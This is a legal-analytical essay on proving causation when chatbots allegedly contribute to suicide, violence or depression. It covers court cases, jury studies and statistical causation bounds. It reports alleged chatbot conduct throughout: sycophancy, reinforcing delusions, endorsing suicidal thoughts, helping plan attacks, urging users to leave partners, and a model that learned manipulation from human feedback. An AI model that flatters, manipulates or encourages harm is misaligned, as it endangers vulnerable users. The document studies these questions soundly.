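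Scope of liability excludes some harms that pass the but-for test. Suppose an assistant carelessly gives a man the wrong opening time for a pharmacy, and a falling branch hits him on his second trip. He would not have been there without the mistake, but the risk of falling branches is not what makes it careless to give the wrong time. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not its exact details.

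### When a free choice breaks the chain

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts use common sense to decide what caused a harm. People trace the harm back through earlier events, but usually stop when they reach a free, deliberate and informed human act that was meant to cause it. A camper who leaves a fire smouldering causes the forest fire if the wind spreads it, but if a stranger pours petrol on the embers to burn the forest down, the stranger causes it.

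Lawyers call the stranger's conduct an *intervening act*, a later act that may break the link between an earlier wrong and the harm. Psychologists have since confirmed that people give special weight to deliberate acts, according to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*.

There are three main exceptions:

- *Foreseeable acts.* A locksmith who fits a faulty lock can be liable for a burglary, because burglary is the risk that makes a faulty lock dangerous.
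- *A special duty.* A hospital that takes charge of a patient may have to protect the patient from self-harm.
- *Impaired judgement.* The act of a young child, or of someone who is delirious or deceived, may not be free and informed.

Hart and Honoré also treated persuasion as a separate kind of link between an act and a harm. Someone who talks a friend into a crime gives the friend a reason to commit it, and can share responsibility even though the friend acts freely. A chatbot's influence is more like this than like the camper's fire. But the law usually holds persuaders liable because they lied, made threats or intended the harm, and a chatbot's intent is hard to establish.

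Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation, so someone whose carelessness had contributed to it was not liable. They made exceptions for defendants who had caused a mental disturbance so severe that the person who died could not understand or control the act, and for hospitals, prisons and others with a duty to prevent suicide. The first exception was narrow, because a person can be deeply depressed and still understand what they are doing.

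In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that, under Florida law, a defendant who owed no legal duty is not liable for another person's suicide, but can take on such a duty by assuming custody and control of that person.

### The quarrel as a lawsuit

Suppose the woman who broke off contact with her brother sues the assistant's developer, arguing that a careful company would have trained the assistant to give balanced advice. To prove cause in fact, she must show that with such advice she would probably have stayed in touch. That is harder to show because the friend who was ready to blame the brother might have led her to break off contact anyway. The Halpern–Pearl definition would still count the assistant's answer as a cause.

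The company would then argue that she is an adult who made up her own mind. Hart and Honoré's principle supports this argument best for the loss of her relationship with her brother, because she meant to end it. The argument is weaker for her depression, which she didn't intend. The five-month delay does not defeat her claim by itself, but it leaves more time for other causes.

She could argue that cutting off a relative is a foreseeable response to an answer that blames him. She could also argue that her choice was not informed. That argument would be much stronger if the assistant had falsely told her that her brother's message contained no apology. If she had been manic and had said so in the chat, she could also rely on impaired judgement. The exception for a special duty probably would not help her, since the company never had custody of her.

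Even if she proved causation, she might lose on another element, because courts are more cautious about compensating emotional harm than physical injury. Her brother would have an even harder case. In *Garcia*, the court dismissed a mother's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct involved no physical contact and was directed at her son rather than her, and she was not present. A brother who never used the assistant could meet similar objections. Many of the harms that ratings miss may therefore never lead to a successful lawsuit, even when causation is clear.

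### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google. She alleged that he became addicted to the app within a couple of months and believed that its characters were real.

A cause in fact can also be hard to identify while events are unfolding. According to her complaint, Setzer's therapist did not know he was using the app and attributed his problems to social media.

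Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports Garcia's argument that the defendants knew, or should have known, what their chatbot would do. Character Technologies replied that it had no special relationship with Setzer that could create a duty. Brittain reported for Reuters that Google said it did not create, design or manage the app.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they could support a claim, so the ruling did not find that the app caused Setzer's death. It dealt with four questions that matter for mediated harm:

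- *Duty.* Garcia conceded that the defendants did not have physical custody of her son. The court still found that she had adequately alleged a duty, because Florida law imposes one on anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be able to control the risk.
- *Product.* The court treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. It reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.
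- *Warnings.* A claimant who already knew the risks, or did not read the warning that was given, cannot show that a missing or poor warning was the proximate cause. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the court accepted this as sufficient.
- *Free speech.* The court was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

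The order discusses suicide when it considers duty, but it does not address whether Setzer's death was an intervening act. The court left that question of causation for later. Garcia could establish a duty based on the foreseeable risk to the public, without relying on the custody exception.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman predicted that the decision would encourage more suits, but warned that early wins of this kind might give claimants false hope. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case ended without an answer on causation, which the order had left open.

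### Raine and the other California cases

Adam Raine, a California student, died by suicide in 2025 at age 16. In August his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

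OpenAI answered in November that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he used it. Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) adds that OpenAI blamed Raine's misuse of the product.

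These arguments concern different legal elements. The earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to cause in fact because they suggest that he might have died even without the chatbot. This is not conclusive, since a person can be at risk for years and still die only because something made the risk worse. The misuse argument treats his conduct as the cause, which may be less persuasive for a distressed 16-year-old than for an adult. In some states, a user's fault reduces compensation instead of ruling it out.

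OpenAI's evidence weakens the family's case on cause in fact, but it could also help them show foreseeability. If Raine told the chatbot about his history and it repeatedly referred him to help, the family can argue that the danger was foreseeable from the conversation itself.

In early 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lets one court manage them together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the claimants' allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline.

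More suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five complaints by private claimants in mid-October, in addition to eight by states. That week the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in San Francisco, one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

Habib's father says that conversations with ChatGPT led his son to believe that a person with his character was bound to suffer. He also says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026. This is an unusually pure case of alleged mediated harm, since the injury is said to have begun with a belief about how life goes for people like Habib. To prove the claim, the family would have to show both where the belief came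 from and what it led to. According to KQED, the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### Violence against other people

If a user attacks someone else, the company can argue that the user's deliberate crime was the intervening act. But the victim did not choose to use the chatbot, so the company can't argue that the victim misused it.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court that December. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). It also alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose" (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit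 claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. The estate alleges that over hundreds of hours, GPT-4o reinforced his belief that family and friends were trying to kill him. It blames the model's sycophancy and a memory feature that carried earlier conversations forward.

The two suits concern the same conversations, but his mother's estate has to deal with an intentional killing and his own estate with the traditional rule on suicide. Both estates could argue that his delusions meant he was not choosing freely. Under the narrow traditional exception to the suicide rule, however, his own estate would have to show that the chatbot caused his mental disturbance or made it much worse, not merely that he was ill while using it.

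OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit because of the state proceedings. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned partly that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. His ruling concerns which court should hear the case and does not decide causation.

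Foreseeability is central to the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman whose husband died in the shooting alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

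She has since argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, reports another suit by Reese Gourley, who survived the attack.

OpenAI's defence would be harder to make if it had known about the particular user. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 allege that it did, and that it failed to report the attacker even though it had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). Plaintiffs in later suits allege that public relations officials overruled the safety team's recommendation to alert the authorities. OpenAI disputes these claims about its decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI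 execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

### How lay people assign causation

Many of these questions may go to juries, whose members bring their own sense of what a cause is. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI*, Carro and Lagnado asked British and American adults to judge a fictional bank hack. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the hack would have been without that party.

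In the first study, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money quickly. The AI decided on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the AI 80 for causality and the user 42.

The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. Participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI when the user told the AI to hack the bank, but rated the AI higher when it chose the method, or both the goal and the method.

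The third study is the most relevant to mediated harm, because it swapped the roles. The AI now gave the instruction and a human carried out the hack. About 160 people took part, and Carro and Lagnado compared their ratings with those from the second study:

| Instruction | Who instructed, and who acted | Causality: instructor, actor | Blame: instructor, actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Human, then AI | 82, 62 | 87, 47 |
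| Hack the bank | AI, then human | 56, 84 | 57, 87 |
| Make money | Human, then AI | 51, 80 | 50, 74 |
| Make money | AI, then human | 27, 93 | 26, 94 |

When the AI told a human to hack the bank, participants held the human mainly responsible but still rated the AI's causality at 56. The human's choice therefore reduced the AI's responsibility without removing it. When the AI asked only for money and the human thought of the crime, the AI's causality rating fell to 27.

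Participants also seemed to separate cause in fact from responsibility. When the AI gave the instruction to hack, they rated the likelihood of the hack at 31 without the AI and 23 without the human, a difference that was not statistically significant. They saw the AI and the human as about equally necessary but gave the human a much higher causality rating. Hart and Honoré's principle predicts this kind of gap.

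The assistant's answer to the woman resembles the request for money if it only said her brother was at fault, and the idea of breaking off contact was hers. It resembles the instruction to hack if the assistant told her to cut him off, as Claude told some users to leave their partners. These experiments suggest that jurors would hold her mainly responsible in both cases, but give more weight to the assistant's part in the second.

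The comparison is limited because the human in the experiment committed an obvious crime and showed no sign of illness or distress. Jurors may judge a frightened teenager or a deluded man differently. They also hear evidence, receive legal instructions and deliberate together.

The fourth study added the AI's developer, again with about 160 people. In one version, the developer's tests showed that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. A malicious user then told the AI to hack. Participants rated the developer's causality about as high as the user's. In the other version, the developer had not run the tests, and the AI chose to hack after an innocent request. The developer's rating was similar to the AI's and not significantly different from the developer's rating in the first version. In both versions, adding the developer lowered the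 user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

A fifth study, of 160 people, split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, this split lowered the user's causality rating from 51 to 25. Describing more of the technology can apparently make a user seem less important, even if the user did the same thing. Lawyers on both sides could try to exploit this.

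The fourth study suggests that jurors would be willing to hold the company responsible even when a user was involved, but in that study the AI committed the crime. None of the five studies tested the causal chain at issue in most of the lawsuits, from a developer to a chatbot to a person who acts.

### Whether a company can foresee one person's reaction

A company may know from research or its own records that some users will react badly to a chatbot, but not know which ones. The claimants in these cases say this knowledge is enough. Tech Justice Law, which represents several families, describes one death as a foreseeable consequence of "deploying inadequately tested AI products at scale". OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University case concerns what it could have known about one man's plan.

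Knowledge of a general risk can be enough for some claims. A carmaker that knows some drivers will crash can foresee injuries from a weak seat belt without knowing which ones. In *Garcia*, the allegations that supported a duty concerned the app's general risks, and the court did not require the company to have known that Setzer himself was in danger. That reasoning fits claims about design, testing and warnings, because a company makes those decisions for all its users. It fits less well when claimants say the company should have stopped or reported a particular person, as the Tumbler Ridge families do, because the company would need some sign of danger from that person's conduct.

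But a large number of users can't establish foreseeability by itself. Suppose one adult in a million attacks someone in a given year for reasons unrelated to AI. A chatbot with 800 million adult users would have about 800 attackers among them, however well its developer designed it. If the law treated all those attacks as foreseeable harm from the chatbot, a company could be liable merely for having many users.

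A more useful question is whether the company knew, or should have known, that its design raised the rate. If sycophancy raised the rate to 1.5 in a million, there would be 400 additional attackers, and the company could foresee that some users would become violent as a result. Such an attack would fall within the first exception to Hart and Honoré's principle, since it is one of the dangers that make the design careless. Judge Seeborg's reasoning suggests that the kind of harm also matters, so evidence that a chatbot increases self-harm might not show that its developer could foresee a killing.

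This argument is about foreseeability and does not prove cause in fact. The company could foresee the 400 additional attackers even if no one knew which of the 1,200 they were.

None of the rulings described here decides whether a chatbot caused a death or an attack. They also leave open whether suicide breaks the chain of causation when a chatbot has allegedly encouraged it, and whether months of agreement from a chatbot can make a competent adult's decision less than free. *Garcia* accepted general knowledge of risk as a basis for duty at a stage when the court had to assume the allegations were true. It did not decide whether that knowledge would establish scope of liability at trial, after the company had presented evidence about the user's history and choices.

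## Proving a harm that is statistical, shared or long delayed

Suppose a careful study finds that 3% of a chatbot's heavy users become depressed within a year, compared with 2% of similar people who don't use it. Among 1,000 heavy users, that means 30 cases instead of 20. If one of the 30 sues, the study is good evidence that the chatbot can cause depression, but it doesn't show whether this user is one of the people it harmed.

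### From an average to one person

The *risk ratio* is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, here 3% / 2% = 1.5. A court needs a different number, the *probability of necessity*. This is the chance that someone who used the chatbot and became depressed would have stayed well without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much data on groups can reveal about it. If the risk is p with the exposure and a smaller q without it, then

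(p − q) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

In the example, the limits are one third and one.

The range is wide because the same figures are consistent with different explanations. The chatbot may have protected nobody, so 20 of the 30 would have become depressed anyway and it caused the other 10. Or it may have protected all 20 people who would otherwise have become depressed and harmed 30 others, so it caused all 30 cases. Tian and Pearl call the assumption that an exposure never prevents the harm *monotonicity*. If this assumption holds, the probability is exactly one third. The assumption is doubtful for chatbots, which may relieve one person's loneliness and deepen another's, but a claimant who wants to show a higher probability has no data on how many people the chatbot protected.

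Both limits also assume *exogeneity*, meaning that the two groups would have had the same risk if neither had used the chatbot. Without it, the formula can mislead badly. In the earlier example of a chatbot that had no effect on loneliness, 150 of 220 heavy users were lonely, compared with 150 of the other 780 people. The risk ratio is about 3.5, and the formula wrongly implies that the chatbot caused at least 72% of the heavy users' cases. Tian and Pearl give a lower limit that allows for such differences between groups:

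(actual rate − rate if nobody had been exposed) / share of people both exposed and harmed

An experiment would show that 30% of people would be lonely without the chatbot, the same as the actual rate, so the lower limit would fall to zero. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that researchers can narrow the limits further if they know part of the causal structure.

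In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not. A risk ratio above 2 puts the lower limit on the probability of causation above one half, which is why some courts look for a doubling of risk. Tian and Pearl call this a conservative reading of the standard, because the true probability can exceed one half even when the ratio is lower.

The rule treats AI harms very unevenly. In an earlier example, 30 in 100 women broke off contact with a brother after an answer that blamed him, compared with 10 in 100 after a balanced one. The risk tripled, so the blaming answer caused at least two thirds of the breaks among the women who received it. But if an assistant raises the yearly rate of depression among a billion users from 2% to 2.1%, it adds a million cases. For each of the 21 million people with depression, the lower limit on the chance that the assistant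 caused it is about 5%, so none of them could win a case on the statistics alone.

A claimant can add evidence about their own case, such as chat logs and medical records. Under the court decisions collected in *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a model jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, claimants need not rule out every other explanation, and jurors may rely on ordinary experience. But if the probability that the defendant caused the harm is no better than even, the judge must find for the defendant.

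### Substantial factors

The same instruction defines the test that California juries apply. A *substantial factor* is anything a reasonable person would think helped cause the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Conduct is not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened anyway, so the test usually gives the same result as the but-for test.

The but-for test has an exception for causes that would each have been enough alone, such as two fires that meet and burn down a house. A California appeal court has extended the exception to cases with more than two causes, where some combinations are enough. This fits the woman who would break off contact with her brother after hearing from any three of five sources that he was at fault. The assistant's answer was not a but-for cause, but a jury could still find that it was a substantial factor.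 The California case involved carcinogens, though, and another court might not extend the reasoning to opinions.

Asbestos cases have their own jury instruction. Doctors can't identify which company's fibres caused a cancer, so a claimant can succeed with expert evidence that exposure to that company's product contributed substantially to the *risk* of cancer. Courts also worry that the word "remote" would make jurors reject claims merely because the exposure happened long ago.

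A similar rule would help someone who had used three chatbots. But it works only if experts can say that each exposure added to the risk, and nobody has shown that each flattering answer adds to a user's risk of depression.

### Market shares and lost chances

Doctors prescribed the drug DES to prevent miscarriage, and some daughters of women who took it developed cancer years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and many daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a daughter to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took. If companies with 50%, 30% and 10% of the market lose a $1 million case, they pay $500,000, $300,000 and $100,000. Under a later ruling,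 the daughter cannot recover the remaining $100,000 from them.

This *market-share liability* is a poor fit for chatbots because users usually know which chatbot they talked to, and their accounts often keep the conversations. Market share is also a bad measure of responsibility when products differ. If two chatbots have equally many users but one causes depression five times as often, an equal split charges its maker too little. The method also only identifies who should pay once it is clear that the product caused the illness. The daughters' cancer was very rare in young women who had not been exposed to DES, whereas depression is common with or without chatbots. The method might suit someone harmed by anonymous posts that any of several AI systems could have written.

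*Loss of chance* is a doctrine from medical negligence. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of cancer reduced a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, but the Washington Supreme Court let the claim go to a jury. Courts that accept the doctrine often award damages for the lost chance, so if they value a death at $1 million, they award $140,000 for a loss of 14 percentage points. California's appeal courts have rejected the doctrine.

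In the study of depression, the chatbot reduced a user's chance of staying well from 98% to 97%. If a court values a case of depression at $100,000, a depressed user would get $1,000 under this formula, which is less than the cost of suing.

A court could instead award each depressed user damages in proportion to the probability that the model caused the depression. If that probability is one third, the 30 users get about $33,300 each, or $1 million in total, which equals the loss from the 10 extra cases. Under a strict doubling rule, they would get nothing. If the risk ratio were just above 2, that rule would compensate every depressed user in full, though nearly half might have become depressed anyway. Proportional damages match the harm better, but they require a reliable risk estimate for a particular model and kind of user.

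### Injuries that take years to appear

Personal injury claims expire, usually after two years in California. Under a *discovery rule*, the period starts only when the injured person suspects, or should suspect, that someone's wrongdoing caused the injury. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a woman exposed to DES had suspected wrongdoing for years but sued only after *Sindell* made a claim practical. The California Supreme Court held that she had sued too late.

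A five-month delay between advice and depression would therefore cause no difficulty. The rule is harder to apply to people who never notice that a chatbot influenced them, such as the Claude users who ended relationships over elaborate false beliefs that they still held. They suspect nothing, so the limitation period may not have started. But a company could argue that a reasonable user would have become suspicious once newspapers reported widely on sycophancy.

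A *long-stop* limit runs from a fixed event, such as the sale of a product, even if nobody yet knows about the injury. It protects companies from claims made after the evidence has disappeared, but it can also end a claim before the illness appears. With a chatbot, it is unclear whether the limit should run from the model's release, its latest update or the conversation itself.

### How chatbots differ from pills and fibres

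A DES pill from 1955 contained the same drug as one from 1965, so a study of one group of patients was useful in cases about another. By contrast, OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of its release. A 90-day study of its users would have described a model that no longer existed, and the results might not have applied to its successor.

People also use several systems at once, and two users of the same model can have very different conversations. Suppose that a tenth of heavy users discuss their relationships, and that flattering answers raise their risk of depression from 2% to 6% but leave other users unaffected. The average risk among heavy users is then 2.4%, only 1.2 times the 2% baseline, so the lower limit on the probability of causation is 17%. Among those who discussed their relationships, the risk triples and the lower limit is 67%. A study that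 measured only hours of use would find the 1.2 ratio and miss the much stronger evidence of causation in the group that was harmed.

Chat logs could identify that tenth. Asbestos claims lack this advantage, since nobody recorded each fibre a worker breathed in. Researchers would still need to know which features of a conversation matter, and the company holds most of the logs.

### The trial of Meta and YouTube

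The closest test of these ideas involved social media. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman. She had used YouTube since age six and Instagram since age nine, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial*. She said features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay had made her addicted. Her injuries included anxiety, depression, self-harm and body dysmorphia.

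Before the trial, the companies argued that K.G.M. could not prove causation. According to Pearl Cohen's *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction* (2026), the court left the question to the jury, partly because experts had testified that the features could cause such harms. The jury still had to decide whether the features had harmed K.G.M. in particular.

*Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal* editorial board's objection that K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child and that most children who use social media have no severe problems. The abuse is a serious alternative explanation for her problems. The second point is weaker, because something that harms only a few children may still have harmed her.

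The jury could find that the apps harmed K.G.M. even if the abuse did too. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors answered yes to whether Meta's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." The question did not mention a doubling of risk. The jurors gave the same answer about YouTube on the court's second verdict form. Waughn (2026) explains in *Meta and Google verdict offers roadmap for future liability claims* that a company can be liable even if other things in a person's life also contributed to the harm. California's instruction on multiple causes makes the same point.

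Another instruction made the jurors' task harder. They could hold the companies liable for the design or operation of their platforms, but not for allowing or recommending other people's content, because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Design and content are hard to separate in practice, because infinite scrolling holds people's attention only if the posts interest them.

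MLex cites K.G.M.'s lawyers as saying the jury voted 10 to 2. California requires only nine of 12 jurors to agree in a civil case. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% of each.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. She found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of its content (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Goldman suggests in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* that they could dispute whether K.G.M. had proved causation cleanly, given her earlier trauma.

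In June, more than 3,300 similar suits were pending in California's courts and about 2,400 in federal court. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection. Meta settled with one of the two plaintiffs, an 18-year-old from Mississippi (*Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026), and Snap then settled with both (*Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, Law360).

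The verdict is somewhat encouraging for people suing chatbot companies. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*, whose authors' group has sued one such company, argues that companies may not always persuade a jury by blaming other events in a claimant's life. It adds that chatbot companies have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection because a chatbot writes its own answers. But K.G.M.'s lawyers could focus the case on features instead of content. A claim about flattery concerns the chatbot's words, so the company is more likely to raise free speech as a defence.

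### Claims by states

States can also sue in ways that don't depend on one person's medical history. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). Because the penalty was based on the number of violations, 75,000 at that rate, the jury did not have to put a dollar value on any particular child's injury.

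In August Meta settled with a much larger group of states. Meta (2026) says 52 attorneys general joined the agreement. Reports of the maximum cost range from $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026) to $18 billion (Holt, *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*, 2026). Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. The company may have settled because it expected to lose or because it wanted certainty, so the size of the payment is weak evidence of how much harm its platforms caused.

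On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for younger users and continues to add safeguards. BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reports that the suits rely on state consumer-protection laws.

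These laws generally allow an attorney general to seek penalties or a court order without proving that anyone in particular was injured. Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act, for example, covers deceptive practices whether or not they misled or harmed anyone. But private claimants usually have to show a loss, and a state seeking refunds for consumers may need evidence of what they lost.

A claim of deception therefore depends on what the company said and whether it was misleading. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while its own tests showed otherwise, a state would not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a death. In the states' federal case against Meta, the judge noted that neither side had identified the actual statements behind the deception claims and ordered the states to do so before trial (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion* (2026)).

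Causation does matter in a claim that a practice was *unfair*. Under the federal test, which many states follow, the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. An average effect can be enough to show this, so the study of depression would be useful evidence even though it can't identify which cases were the 10 extra ones. But the penalties go to the state, so the people harmed may get nothing.

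A *public nuisance* claim, which concerns harm to a whole community, also avoids singling out individuals. In February 2026 a federal judge allowed a school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, to proceed with such a claim against social media companies (*Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026)). A district can seek to recover what it has spent on many pupils' problems, but it still has to show that the platforms contributed to them.

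### European rules on proof

In 2024, the European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive to help individual claimants. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Compensation covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so the woman could claim for diagnosed depression but not for the loss of her brother's company.

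Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts have to presume some of these in certain situations:

- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, the court presumes the defect.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

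The company can rebut each presumption. The Directive does not give a percentage for "likely", so it is unclear whether a probability of one third would be enough. Depression also has so many causes that a court might not consider it a typical effect of a flattering chatbot.

Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The final deadline is 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product restarts that deadline, which partly addresses the problem of models that change after release.

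Bad advice may not count as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The revised Directive also says that information is not a product. A chatbot company could rely on this, but a claimant could answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the advice.

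Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

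A regulator can therefore act before anyone is hurt. The ban also covers systems that have the *effect* of distorting behaviour, so regulators need not prove that the company intended it. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 mention a system that learns manipulative techniques because they exploit human feedback, much as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did. But regulators still have to show that the system caused people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. Ordinary flattery may also not count as manipulation, even if it leads to the same decision.

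### Duties that apply before harm

Legislators could go further and require companies to meet *ex ante* duties, which apply before harm occurs, such as running long trials, publishing the results or avoiding certain training signals. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that regulation has an advantage over lawsuits when harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. All three apply to a million extra cases of depression. No single victim has enough at stake to pay for a trial with 630,000 participants, but the company already has enough users to run one.

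The main objection is that such duties may penalise harmless influence. Calvert cites the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who observes that novels and television series also use cliffhangers to keep people's attention. A rule against changing users' decisions would penalise an assistant that persuades someone to see a doctor. Even a rule limited to manipulation would lead companies to flag many harmless conversations if they had to enforce it one conversation at a time. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is seriously manipulative, and a filter catches all of these but also flags 2% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 100 manipulative ones and about 2,000 harmless ones. A company fined for each missed case would have good reason to make its chatbot bland.

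This objection is strong against bans that depend on judging individual conversations, but much weaker against a duty to measure outcomes. Under such a duty, a randomised trial would count benefits as well as harms, and nobody would have to decide which conversations were manipulative. The duty would cost money, intrude on users' privacy and still miss harms the trial did not measure.

A duty to measure could also make companies reluctant to look closely for harm. K.G.M.'s lawyers used Meta's own research on young users, including an internal study called Project Myst, to argue that the company had concealed known harms. Waughn points out that laws increasingly require companies to document such risks, and that people can then use those documents to sue them. A company that chooses its own tests has a reason to choose ones that will find little, so the duty would work better if a regulator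 chose which outcomes to measure and how long the trial should last.
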